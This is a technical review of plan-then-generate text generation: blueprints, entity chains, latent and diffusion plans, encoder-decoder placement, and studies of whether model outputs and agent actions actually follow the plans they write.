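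Random order hardly changes the summary score but lowers the blueprint score by almost four points. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since no model can predict a random order. The steady summary score suggests that the model can write about equally well from an unsorted list. Sorting still matters for control, because training on shuffled plans doesn't teach a model to follow the order of an edited plan.

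Putting each answer before its question gains two points, although people would find the reverse more natural. Narayan and colleagues don't explain the gain, but the question may be easier to predict once the answer is fixed, since the question generator also worked in that order.

Even filtered blueprints can be very long. The average SummScreen blueprint has 28 question-answer pairs and about 470 words, almost four times the length of the recap. The software can't reliably detect when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. Human raters put redundancy at 96% for the SummScreen blueprints and 7% for the AQuaMuSe ones. The paper describes these figures as shares of question-answer pairs, but they seem more likely to be shares of plans containing a repeat. On a three-point coherence scale, the SummScreen blueprints scored 2.0 and the AQuaMuSe ones 2.9. All of these blueprints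 were extracted from human-written texts, as training plans are, so the problems existed before any model learned to generate plans.

The recipe also needs adjustment for new material. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it with different software for story and television summaries. The rheme filter sometimes deleted every pair, so they had to skip it in those cases.

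### Comparing the units

Researchers have also tried plans made of questions alone, of keyphrases and of short statements about events.

| Plan | What a reader can see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Entity chain | Names, dates and numbers, with sentence breaks | Relations between entities, causes, tone, and any claim without a name or number |
| Question-answer blueprint | Individual facts in order | How the facts connect, many causes, most of the tone |
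| Questions only | Topics in order | The answers, including any wrong ones |
| Keyphrases with positions | Important wording and its place in each sentence | How the phrases relate, and most of the other words |
| Event statements | Who does what, in order | Details such as dates, and often motives |

An entity chain for the Mustang text would list both companies and all the years, but it wouldn't show which company built the car when. The question-answer blueprint matches each company with the years it built the car. A blueprint could also capture the message of *Frozen*, with a question about what the film encourages people to embrace.

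Causes are harder to capture because every answer has to be a name or a simple noun phrase, so a reason that takes a whole clause can't be an answer, although part of it may end up in a question. About three quarters of the questions in the AQuaMuSe and WikiCatSum blueprints are "what" questions. Better question generation would not solve everything. Fu describes a study of 28 German texts in which the researchers had trouble representing contrast, concession, restatement and background as questions.

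Narayan and colleagues asked raters how much information human-written texts contained beyond the blueprints extracted from them, on a scale from 1 (none) to 3 (a lot). The averages were 1.4 on SummScreen, 1.9 on AQuaMuSe and 2.0 on WikiCatSum. The very long SummScreen blueprints left out the least, so a shorter, more readable plan may have to leave out more.

A plan can consist of questions without answers. *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) presents a web application that summarises pages found for a user's query. For the version in which people write their own plans, the researchers deleted the answers from the existing training blueprints, since users can't be expected to know the answers to their own questions. This makes the plan easier to write but less useful for checking facts. "What did the Titanic hit that caused it to sink?" shows that the summary will cover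 the cause of the sinking, but if the model is about to name the wrong object, the mistake appears only in the finished text. Visible answers let users correct the plan. In the paper's question-answer plan for "Why is the sky blue?", the first pair was wrong, and a user could remove it before the model rewrote the summary.

**Keyphrases with positions.** *PAIR* (Hua and Wang, 2020) generates arguments, opinion articles and news reports from a plan that resembles a text with blanks. The plan assigns each keyphrase to a sentence and a position within it, and sets the length of each sentence. The keyphrases are noun and verb phrases that contain at least one word typical of the topic, so they can cover actions and ideas that an entity chain would miss. Hua and Wang extracted them from the reference texts and supplied them as input. The planner therefore arranges the content but doesn't select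 it, which makes its task much easier than FROST's.

The keyphrases cover between 26% and 33% of the content words in the reference texts. When Hua and Wang used plans taken from the references, adding positions raised the BLEU score for arguments from 26.4 to 36.1. Human judges rated the coherence of the texts 3.8 out of 5 with positions and 4.0 without, a difference that was not significant. Exact positions probably help a model reproduce the reference wording more than they help it write a better argument.

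A list of phrases also doesn't show whether one idea supports another, causes it or contrasts with it. Hua and Wang checked whether PAIR started sentences with the same kinds of linking words as human writers. It matched the writers best on links such as cause and condition, and less well on comparison and addition. They concluded that controlling content was not enough to capture the relations between sentences.

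**Event statements.** For long stories, Grenander and colleagues wanted plans that follow the plot. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model than the one they were training, read each reference summary and list its main events in short sentences. One statement in a plan for a science-fiction story is "Gravgak knocks Linden unconscious." An entity chain with the same two names would also fit a story in which Linden attacked Gravgak. The statement omits a detail from the reference summary, that Linden was trying to help Gravgak at the time.

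Some of this loss is deliberate, because Grenander and colleagues told Claude to leave out specific details, which models are more likely to make up. They checked 20 of the plans by hand and found that more than 98% of the statements agreed with the reference summary. The plans covered 99% of the key facts in the SummScreen summaries but only 84% in the much longer SQuALITY ones. Claude's plans are better training plans than the highly repetitive SummScreen blueprints, but training a small model on Claude's plans did not make its summaries clearly more accurate.

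A plan can also combine event statements with questions. In another version, Grenander and colleagues attached question-answer pairs, such as how long Linden is unconscious ("a few weeks"), to the events. This restores some of the missing detail but makes the plan longer.

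## How is a plan built into an encoder-decoder model?

Once every training example has an input *d*, a plan *b* and a text *s*, developers must decide which network writes the plan and how to use the plan when generating the text. They can train one model to plan and another to write, or train a single model to do both. Narayan and colleagues tried both approaches with their question-answer blueprints, along with a compromise in which the model writes only the answers before the text. All versions start from the same 3-billion-parameter LongT5 model, which makes them easier to compare than most systems in this field.

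### Three ways to divide the work

In the table, *a* stands for the answers in a blueprint and *q* for the questions.

| Design | What the training teaches | Steps when generating | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Model 1 writes *b* from *d*. Model 2 writes *s* from *d* and *b*. | Run model 1, add its plan to the input, run model 2 | p₁(b ∣ d) · p₂(s ∣ b, d) |
| End-to-end | One model writes *b* and then *s* as a single sequence | Run the model once | p(b ∣ d) · p(s ∣ b, d) |
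| Multitask | One model writes *a* and then *s*, or *a* and then *q*, depending on the request | Run the model for *a* and *s*, then run it again from the same *a* to get *q* | p(a ∣ d) · p(s ∣ a, d), then p(q ∣ a, d) |

The end-to-end design needs no new parts. Developers put the plan in front of the text in each training example and train the model as usual. Because the decoder works from left to right, the plan is already in its context when it starts on the text, just as earlier sentences are. For one example, the quantity that training reduces is

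−log p(b, s|d) = −log p(b|d) − log p(s|b, d)

so the model learns to plan and to write from the plan at the same time. One difference between training and use remains. In training, the text follows a plan that software extracted from the reference, while in use it follows the model's own plan, mistakes included. FROST, the summariser that plans with entity chains, has the same design.

The multitask model generates a blueprint's answers and questions separately. It is trained to output the answers followed by the text on half of its examples, and the answers followed by the questions on the other half. A short instruction before the input specifies the task. At generation time, the model first writes answers and a text. The software then runs the model again, forcing the decoder to start with the same answers, and the model generates the questions. Together, the questions and answers look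 like an ordinary blueprint to the reader.

The text, however, never depends on the questions. It is finished before they exist, and the probabilities reflect this:

p(s, q|a, d) = p(s|a, d) · p(q|a, d)

Deleting every question or replacing it with nonsense would not change a word of the text. Training the model to write questions may still improve its texts in general, since both tasks adjust the same weights.

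This matters because much of a blueprint's information is in its questions. The answers in the Shelby Mustang plan include "Ford" and "1965 to 1968", so a text could follow them and still say, wrongly, that Ford built the car in those years. The question about Shelby American's years would prevent this error, but the multitask model writes it too late to guide the text. Something similar seems to have happened with the *CSI* episode. The multitask summary says "Their investigation leads to Jackpot's pretzels as the killer", although Jackpot's is a restaurant. Narayan and colleagues attribute this to the less detailed plan.

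In their work on stories, Grenander and colleagues weakened the link between plan and summary further. Their multitask model learns to write a plan and a summary from the document as separate tasks, so the summary does not depend on the plan. They accepted this because they hoped shorter outputs would be better.

### Why did separate models do worse?

The two-stage system was clearly the weakest. Each cell below shows the RougeLSum score of the text, followed by that of the plan if there is one.

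| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5 without a plan | 61.43 | 41.00 | 31.22 |
| Two-stage | 46.34 / 36.61 | 37.84 / 24.27 | 19.07 / 21.63 |
| End-to-end | 58.96 / 54.16 | 39.78 / 45.40 | 28.22 / 34.49 |
| Multitask | 59.24 / 54.88 | 42.34 / 46.95 | 31.88 / 35.23 |

On AQuaMuSe, joint training raised the text's score from 46.34 to 58.96. The plan's score rose more, from 36.61 to 54.16. The second model in the two-stage system could still read the source documents, so in principle it could have made up for a bad plan, but its text scored well below the jointly trained model's.

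Narayan and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of predicting a blueprint from the input alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because the end-to-end model also writes its plan from the input alone. The difference must lie in how the models learn or search. A jointly trained model is trained to write the summary as well as the plan, which may help it learn which parts of the input matter. The search could also help a little. It keeps the five most probable partial outputs at each step, so an end-to-end model can still drop a plan that leads to an improbable text, provided a rival plan has survived that long. A two-stage system can't do this because its plan is fixed before it starts writing the text. No experiment in the paper separates these possibilities.

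Another two-stage system failed at a later point, when writing from the plan. Hu, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PLANET*, generated counter-arguments and newspaper opinion pieces from a statement and an unordered set of keyphrases. For comparison, they trained one BART model (another pretrained encoder-decoder) to sort the keyphrases into sentences and a second BART to write from that plan. The plans covered more than 95% of the keyphrases, but the finished texts used fewer of them than any other system's texts in the test. On counter-arguments, BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs, was 32.4 for the two-stage system and 36.7 for a single BART with no planning step. The second BART had been trained on plans taken from human texts, and the planner's arrangements may have differed from those.

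The evidence against separate training is fairly strong, but the evidence for joint planning is mixed. On AQuaMuSe, LongT5 without a plan beat every blueprint model on ROUGE. The multitask model scored higher than LongT5 on the other two datasets, by 1.3 and 0.7 points, but the 0.7-point gain was not significant.

Researchers still build modular planners. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025) compares a joint model with a pair of separately trained models, using plans made of questions. In the separate version, the summary model takes the predicted questions as input along with the document. Developers can then replace the planner without retraining the summary model, which a joint model does not allow.

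### Does it matter where the plan goes?

A plan can influence the text through the encoder or the decoder. If the plan is part of the encoder's input, it can affect how the encoder represents the document. If it is at the start of the decoder's output, the encoder processes the document without it, and the decoder has to combine the plan with the encoded document. Trying an edited plan takes less computation in the decoder, since the software can keep the encoded document and rerun only the decoder.

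Narayan and colleagues compared the two positions in their FROST experiments. To keep planner quality from affecting the comparison, they supplied an "oracle" plan, the entity chain of the human-written summary. ROUGE-1 in this table counts the single words shared by the generated and human-written summaries.

| Position of the oracle chain | XSum ROUGE-1 | XSum entity F1 | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail entity F1 |
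|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 47.56 | 53.48 | 44.05 | 49.93 |
| Encoder, after the article | 56.58 | 93.59 | 56.46 | 82.41 |
| Encoder, before the article | 57.60 | 97.90 | 61.66 | 97.43 |
| Decoder, before the summary | 58.24 | 98.59 | 61.85 | 97.31 |

The paper concludes that plans work better in the decoder than in the encoder, especially for summaries that reword their source heavily, but its results support this only weakly. On XSum, putting the plan in the decoder scores 0.64 points higher on ROUGE-1 and 0.69 points higher on entity F1, whereas using an oracle chain at all raises ROUGE-1 by about ten points. On CNN/DailyMail, putting the plan in the encoder scores very slightly higher on entity F1. The decoder-side model, FROST, also had extra pretraining with entity chains that the encoder-side models lacked, which alone could explain such small differences.

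The chain's position in the encoder's input made a bigger difference. Moving the chain from after the article to before it raised entity F1 on CNN/DailyMail by 15 points. Truncation is the likely reason. The software cut inputs off at 1,024 tokens on that dataset and at 512 on XSum, so a chain placed after a long article may have been partly or wholly lost.

The oracle test indicates that a model can follow a good plan in its encoder input almost perfectly. The poor results of two-stage systems on AQuaMuSe therefore probably come from bad plans, or from how the writer model handles them, rather than from giving it the plan as input. Entity chains are much simpler than blueprints, though, so this evidence is only indirect.

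The practical argument for putting the plan in the decoder is stronger than the argument from scores. FROST writes its own plan, whereas a model that takes a plan as input needs another system to supply it. CTRLsum, a 2020 system by Junxian He and colleagues, uses a separate tagger to pick keywords from the article and feeds them to the encoder. With automatic plans on CNN/DailyMail, CTRLsum scored slightly higher than FROST on ROUGE-1 (45.65 to 45.11) and slightly lower on entity F1 (51.69 to 53.22). FROST's summaries averaged 66 tokens, compared with 74 for CTRLsum's and 61 for the human-written ones.

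### The cost in length

A plan in the decoder takes up room that the text could have used. This is a minor problem for entity chains, which are short. For blueprints it is serious:

| Dataset | Words in the text | Words in blueprint and text together |
|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe | 114 | 273 |
| WikiCatSum | 116 | 291 |
| SummScreen | 127 | 598 |

The average SummScreen target is longer than the 512 tokens that Narayan and colleagues allowed the decoder. The recap comes last, so it gets cut short. For the *CSI* episode, the end-to-end model wrote a 33-word recap that doesn't mention how anyone died. The human recap has 50 words and mentions the dead man's eating disorder.

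The multitask design is mainly a response to this problem, because only the answers have to fit in front of the text. It scored 3.7 RougeLSum points higher than the end-to-end model on SummScreen, 2.6 higher on WikiCatSum and 0.3 higher on AQuaMuSe. The cutoff can't explain all of these gains, because a typical WikiCatSum target should fit within 512 tokens. Some of the gain there probably reflects the general difficulty of writing long sequences.

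Using separate models for planning and writing avoids part of the problem, because the second model writes only the text. But the planner still has to write the whole blueprint, which then takes up space in the second model's input alongside the transcript. That input was limited to 4,096 tokens, too few for an average SummScreen transcript even without the plan. Another option is to plan and write one sentence at a time, which keeps each plan short.

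Developers can raise the output limit on newer models, but generation still takes longer because a SummScreen recap with its blueprint needs nearly five times as many decoder runs as the recap alone.

### Plans that people cannot read

The 2025 survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* divides plan-then-generate systems into symbolic ones, whose plans people can read, and latent ones, whose plans are vectors of numbers and take up no words. Both kinds produce the plan, *z*, before the text. The content of a latent plan can be learned in training, so no one has to choose beforehand whether it consists of entities, questions or events.

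Some systems combine a readable plan with hidden variables. *Long and Diverse Text Generation with Planning-based Hierarchical Variational Model* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that writes Chinese advertisements for clothes from lists of attributes. The model first draws a random vector, called the planning variable. For each sentence in turn, a planner uses this vector to give each attribute a probability of belonging to that sentence, and keeps the attributes above 0.5. The resulting groups of attributes form a readable plan. Before writing each sentence, the model draws another random vector that influences the wording.

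Training has to make these vectors useful without a correct value to aim for. The method is to maximise a lower bound on the probability of the human text, which for the planning variable is

log p(s|d) ≥ E[log p(s|d, z)] − KL(q(z|d, s) ‖ p(z|d))

During training, a helper network *q* uses the human text to propose values of *z*. The first term is high if those values make the text easy to reproduce. The second penalizes proposals that differ from what the model would draw from the input alone, since the human text won't be available when the model generates new text.

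The output was much more varied. Of its four-word sequences, 73% were distinct, compared with 18% for the record planner of Puduppully and colleagues. Only 4% of the texts repeated a four-word sequence, compared with 37%. The model also used slightly more of the attributes (87.1% versus 86.0%). But most of the variety came from the wording. Removing the sentence variables lowered the share of distinct sequences to 42.3%, while removing the planning variable lowered it only to 70.5%. The planning variable helped more with completeness, raising the share of attributes included in the plan from 94.4% to 98.4%.

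A user of this system can see which attributes will appear in which sentence, but not what the random vectors contribute. Someone who dislikes the arrangement can draw again, but can't predict what will change. In a test with ten draws for each of 100 products, raters gave the texts an average of 4.27 out of 5.

In PLANET, Hu and colleagues keep the whole plan inside the decoder, as one vector per sentence. They put a special marker before every sentence, and the decoder's vector at that marker serves as the sentence's plan. The vector draws on all earlier sentences and plan vectors, and every word of the new sentence can draw on it. An extra training task gives the vector some content by having the model use it to predict the important words of the coming sentence, as an unordered "bag of words". Another task trains the model to score the human text above damaged versions, such as ones with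 the sentences shuffled or half of them replaced.

On counter-arguments, PLANET reached a BLEU-2 of 38.6, compared with 36.7 for BART without planning. Three judges rated 50 outputs per task for coherence, giving PLANET's counter-arguments 2.89 out of 5 and BART's 2.47. For opinion articles, the ratings were 3.47 and 3.19. The prediction task contributed only a little. In a version without the scoring task, removing the prediction task lowered BLEU-2 from 38.4 to 37.9, still above BART. The same judges rated how correctly each system used its keyphrases, and PLANET outscored every rival, including the two-stage system. Coherence was compared with the two-stage system only by an automatic score, on which PLANET came first and the two-stage system last.

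The predicted words show only part of the plan. In a counter-argument to the claim that absolute free speech doesn't exist, PLANET predicted "consequences, legal, illegal" for the third sentence, which says that "the consequences should be the consequences" for saying something "in a legal way". The list gets the topic right but doesn't show what the sentence will claim or which side it will take. A user also can't steer the text by changing the list, because PLANET computes both the list and the sentence from the vector, and the sentence doesn't depend on the list. The multitask model's questions have the same limitation.

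**Planning by diffusion.** Some newer systems make the latent plan by diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps, as many image generators do. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) added diffusion to GPT-2 Large, a decoder-only model. After reading the opening of a text, the model takes 50 steps to turn noise into a vector of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the continuation, then writes the continuation from that vector. In one check with the opening "I went to the carnival and", supplying the vector of a particular continuation raised the probability mostly of content words, such as "ring toss" and "gold fish".

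Such a plan can control properties that a list of entities or questions leaves out, such as sentiment and toxicity. A small classifier trained to recognise one of these properties can push the vector in the desired direction at each step, without retraining the language model. But a blueprint lets a user edit specific details, such as changing 2005 to 2004, which seems hard to do with a classifier.

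### What do sampled latent plans control?

With a readable plan, people can edit one item and see whether the text changes to match. Latent plans allow only cruder tests, such as swapping one plan for another. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent set of these tests, on a system it introduces called Predictive-State Flows. The system divides a 1,024-token document into eight blocks and first generates one vector per block from noise. A decoder then writes all eight blocks in parallel. Each vector represents what should come next, given the earlier blocks, and the decoder chooses the exact words.

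One test altered a real document's plan vectors and measured the decoder's error in predicting the document's words. The error rose by 8.0% with another document's plan, by 7.1% with an average plan, and by only 2.6% when the document's own vectors were kept but reordered after the first. The test probably understates these seemingly small effects, because the decoder was given the correct earlier words of each block and could infer the topic from them.

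The effects were larger when the model wrote freely. He and colleagues replaced each sampled plan with the same average plan and kept the decoder's random choices fixed. The rate of abrupt topic changes, measured by vocabulary, rose from 12–14% to 30–47%. When they turned finished documents back into vectors, 98% were closer to their own plan than to another document's. So the plans help keep a document on its subject, although even with them the model changed topic abruptly more often than human writers, whose rate is 3.6%.

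These tests show that the plan as a whole makes a difference, but not what any part of it means. The experiments also used small models (up to 677 million parameters) that mostly wrote without a source document, a setup that can't show whether a latent plan would select the right facts from a source.

Training a second program to decode the vectors might make them readable, but the information it finds may not be what the model uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found such a mismatch in ordinary language models with no separate planning step. Small classifiers could detect information about upcoming text in the models' vectors at a line break. The researchers then altered vectors inside the models to see which ones affected the output. They found that all the Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and all the Llama-3 models up to 70 billion relied on the vector at the last word, not the one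 at the line break.

Direct steering can also fail. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) examined two models that reason in vectors before they answer in words. Pushing those vectors in a chosen direction had little effect on the words that followed, and the models' token probabilities changed abruptly when they switched to language. Such reasoning is a different task from planning a text, and the diffusion systems above show that steering can work. But a developer who relies on a latent plan for control has to test each kind of change separately, because there is no readable plan to compare with the output.

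## Does the plan show how the text came about?

Narayan and colleagues show the opening of a Wikipedia-style article on the writer Abraham Verghese, generated by a blueprint model that plans and writes one sentence at a time. The plan for the first sentence has two question-answer pairs, one giving Verghese's birthplace as Ethiopia and the other giving his parents' country of origin as India. The sentence includes both facts and adds that the parents were teachers from Kerala. Later, the plan gives 2007 as the year Verghese's novel *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize, and the text repeats this, but the novel came out in 2009 and never won the prize.

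The example is a good argument for readable plans. The plan already contains the false prize, so the mistake arose before the wording. Omissions are also easier to spot in a short list than in a paragraph, such as the fact that Verghese is a doctor, which is missing from all six pairs.

The teachers from Kerala are a problem, though, because nothing in the plan accounts for them. Narayan and colleagues describe blueprints as "a comprehensive explanation for model predictions", on the grounds that an erroneous plan leads to an erroneous summary. That description combines three claims, which need different evidence:

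- The text matches the plan. Whatever the plan lists appears in the text, and little else does.
- The text depends on the plan. With the same input and a different plan, the model would have written a correspondingly different text.
- The plan reveals why the model chose this content.

A text can match a plan without depending on it, and it can depend on a plan that contains no reasons at all.

### A route around the plan

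Nothing in the formula for a blueprint model's text, p(s|b, d), forces the decoder to use the plan *b* rather than the input *d*. In the extreme case,

p(s|b, d) = p(s|d) for every plan b

and the model prints a plan, then writes what it would have written anyway. The two would still usually agree, because the same network derived both from the same documents.

Some invented numbers show how misleading this agreement can be. Suppose the text mentions India 95% of the time when the plan contains the pair about Verghese's parents, and 90% of the time when someone deletes that pair. The effect of the pair is

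P(India in text | pair in plan, d) − P(India in text | pair deleted, d) = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

Anyone who only compared plans with texts would see 95% agreement, although the plan accounts for just five percentage points of it.

A strict pipeline, p(s|b), closes this route because it generates the text from the plan alone, so two inputs with the same plan get the same distribution of texts. Kerala could then reach the text only through the plan or from what the network learned in training. Errors still occur, as the wrong relations in the WebNLG texts of Moryossef and colleagues showed.

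When a fact is in both the plan and the source, training doesn't determine which one the model uses, because it rewards the model for making the human text probable and either can help with that. But only the training plan shows which facts the human writer picked and in what order, so a model that ignores the plan has to predict these without it. One would therefore expect trained models to rely on the plan mostly for selection and order, and less for the details of each fact.

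### How closely do texts match their plans?

Narayan and colleagues had three trained raters compare texts with their blueprints, using 100 examples per dataset. The raters checked whether the text mentioned each question-answer pair and whether it contradicted the pair, and they rated how much information it added from 1 (none) to 3 (a lot). The last column gives the automatic grounding score.

| Dataset | Writer | Pairs absent from text | Pairs contradicted | New information | Automatic grounding |
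|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe | End-to-end | 6.3% | 4.1% | 1.79 | 69.5 |
| | Multitask | 13.2% | 13.6% | 2.06 | 52.0 |
| | Iterative | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.77 | 69.4 |
| | Human | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.88 | – |
| WikiCatSum | End-to-end | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.74 | 82.9 |
| | Multitask | 5.8% | 3.7% | 1.91 | 62.1 |
| | Iterative | 2.8% | 2.9% | 1.90 | 80.4 |
| | Human | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.02 | – |
| SummScreen | End-to-end | 26.6% | 5.3% | 1.76 | 54.5 |
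| | Multitask | 63.0% | 8.7% | 2.60 | 21.2 |
| | Iterative | 12.0% | 2.8% | 1.53 | 70.8 |
| | Human | 4.5% | 3.9% | 1.39 | – |

On the two datasets built from web pages, the end-to-end and iterative models match their plans well. The match is much worse on the television recaps, where a reader relying on the multitask model's plan to learn what a recap covers would be wrong about nearly two in three items.

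The multitask model's text doesn't depend on its questions, so the two can use the same answer differently. The end-to-end model's missing items are probably due instead to the output limit that cuts its television recaps short.

The human rows show that a plan can match a text almost perfectly even when the text doesn't depend on it. Software extracted those blueprints from finished texts, so the writers can't have used them. Yet the raters found 95% to 98% of the pairs in the texts, a closer match than any of the three models achieved.

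The human rows also give a rough idea of the measurement error. A pair extracted from a text should be present in it, so the few that raters marked as absent or contradicted must be errors in extraction or rating. The iterative model's contradiction rate of 2.8% on SummScreen is no higher than this level of error.

All the models added information that wasn't in their plans, as in the Kerala example. The multitask model averaged 2.60 on SummScreen, close to the top of the scale. A reader can't assume that every claim in a text can be traced to the plan, even when the text includes every pair in the plan.

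The automatic scores are lower than the raters' judgements would suggest, partly because they depend on word overlap and on a question-answering model that makes mistakes. By both measures, the multitask model matches its plans worst. Narayan and colleagues also scored the two-stage system automatically. Its texts were poor, but its grounding score on WikiCatSum was 79.5, close to the end-to-end model's 82.9, so its second network seems to have followed bad plans quite closely.

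### Changing the plan and keeping the input

To test whether the text depends on the plan, researchers have to change the plan and keep the input the same. The oracle test of entity chains did this with an encoder-decoder. The model reproduced nearly all the entities in the chains it received. On XSum, some of those names and numbers weren't in the articles, so the model could hardly have found them anywhere but in the chain.

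That was an easy test, because every substituted plan suited its article. Researchers have run harder tests on decoder-only models. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained four such models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to write a "preplan" before solving a mathematics problem. A preplan identifies the type of problem, the tools that might help and the likely pitfalls, without doing any calculation. The model then writes a plan and a solution.

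According to the preplan in one example, an equation could be factored and each factor gave a family of solutions. The model then counted all 117 solutions, while a model that started with an ordinary plan found only 84.

Wang and Zhang then replaced the preplan and let each model continue from there. The table shows accuracy on 500 problems, taking each model's most common answer from 16 attempts.

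| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 65.8 |
| Its own, with the sentences shuffled | 96.4 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| Generic, with no content | 94.2 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 59.4 |
| From a different problem | 46.8 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

A preplan from a different problem lowered the models' scores by between 29 and 57 points, so the preplan certainly affected their output. But Qwen3-4B still scored 94.2% with an uninformative preplan. A good preplan raised this model's score by three points, while a bad one lowered it by fifty. The model was sensitive to the preplan but didn't need it much, presumably because it could infer most of what it needed from the question.

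Wang and Zhang conclude that the models rely on the content of the preplan rather than its order. This fits three of the four models, but Llama lost eight points when the sentences were out of order and did slightly worse than it did with the generic preplan.

Accuracy also shows only that the wrong preplan did damage, not that the solution followed it. Training encouraged dependence on the preplan, because part of the reward came from a judge model that scored how well each plan followed from its preplan. Wang and Zhang swapped preplans only in models trained with that reward, so the results may not apply to models that learned only by imitating examples, as the blueprint models did.

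In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing a model's written intermediate structure changes its answer in the right way. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into an answer, so each edit had exactly one correct result. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum of those judgments. In another, it traces the variables in a short program step by step and then gives the output. After each edit, the researchers kept the input the same and asked for the answer again.

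They tested 12 models. These are the results for the two largest:

| Task | Written structure | Llama-3.1 70B: answer fits its own structure / the edited one | Qwen3-235B: answer fits its own structure / the edited one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry | True-or-false rubric | 70% / 77% | 83% / 83% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 81% / 74% | 45% / 12% |
| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 47% / 64% | 66% / 77% |
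| Predicting a program's output | Trace of the variables | 60% / 47% | 74% / 17% |

Qwen3-235B's answers were usually consistent with its own program traces but rarely with the edited ones. Somov and colleagues think that strong coding models work out the output from the program itself, which is still in the prompt. In the grading task, models did poorly without the rubric, so they had no such shortcut, and both models followed the edited structure at least as often as their own. So the models depended on the written structure when the input was not enough to produce the answer, and tended to bypass it otherwise.

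Instructions did little to change this. The strongest prompt told the models to treat the structure as the ultimate truth. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of answers that were consistent both before and after the edit from 52% to 63% in grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in claim checking. Training the model to prefer responses that followed the edits worked better in grading, raising the share to 73%.

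In claim checking, the same training raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that fit its own structures from 72% to 93%. But the share that was consistent both before and after the edit stayed at about 30%. An evaluation that only compared structures with answers would have shown a large improvement.

Adding a bottleneck, where the models had to pass the structure to a program that computed the answer, helped far more. In most cases, the gap between consistency before the edit and consistency across both versions shrank to under three points. But the program also took over the calculation, so some of the gain probably came from fewer slips in applying the rule. Such slips are a less likely explanation for the program-tracing results, because the larger Qwen models were better at code yet worse at following edited traces.

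The models generally followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a plan by hand.

Encoder-decoder text generators could also bypass their plans, since they too see the input next to the plan, but the percentages don't carry over to them. A program has one correct output, which the input determines, while an article has many acceptable summaries and the plan picks out one of them. The planning studies also fine-tuned their encoder-decoders on plans taken from the texts the models had to produce, whereas Somov and colleagues mostly relied on prompts. Both differences should make text generators depend more on their plans for selecting and ordering content, in line with the entity-chain result. They are probably least likely to follow the plan where it disagrees with the source on a detail, such as a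 date.

### When an agent declares a plan

Language models now also write plans for actions. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses one action at a time, for example to fix a software bug or fill in a web form. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view. A checking program counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in order, even if it took other actions in between.

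| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs that kept the plan, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Errands in a simulated home | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 12–25% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 42–68% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but leaves out the Gemma model's 12% on software bugs. The agents kept longer plans less often. In the simulated home, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longest.

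These figures are rough. Skipping a single step is enough to fail, and the checker agreed only weakly with two human annotators (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34). The annotators agreed with each other barely more (0.35), so part of the problem may be that it is unclear what counts as carrying out a step.

An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. If it expects to find a mug on the table and the table is empty, it should do something else. A summariser doesn't have this reason to depart from its plan, because nothing new happens between its plan and its text. The agent results are therefore a reason to doubt that a model will follow a plan just because the plan is in its context, but they are weak evidence of how often a summariser would ignore one.

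Oota and colleagues also built control programs that carried out each type of plan as written. In the simulated home, the best program raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48% to 92%, but that program had an unfair advantage because it tried several plans and kept the best result. On software bugs, a program that split the task into subgoals raised the same model's success rate from 36% to 44%.

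Reading the plans wouldn't have helped much in predicting whether a run would succeed. A judge model rated the plans from the simulated home, and its ratings correlated with success at 0.18 at most. With DeepSeek-V4, one type of plan scored 2.84 out of 3 and succeeded 64% of the time, while another scored 2.53 and succeeded 91%.

### Where did the plan come from?

Even if a text depends completely on its plan, the model still has to produce the plan, and a blueprint model computes p(b|d) in the same unreadable vectors that it uses for everything else. The pair about the Man Booker Prize doesn't show whether the model misread a web page, mixed up two novels or made the whole thing up. It also doesn't show why the model included a prize but left out Verghese's medical career.

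A model's choices can also appear in those vectors well before they appear in the text. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal components for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break.

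When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The planned word had shaped the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers also injected the component for a new word in 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found components for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan this way.

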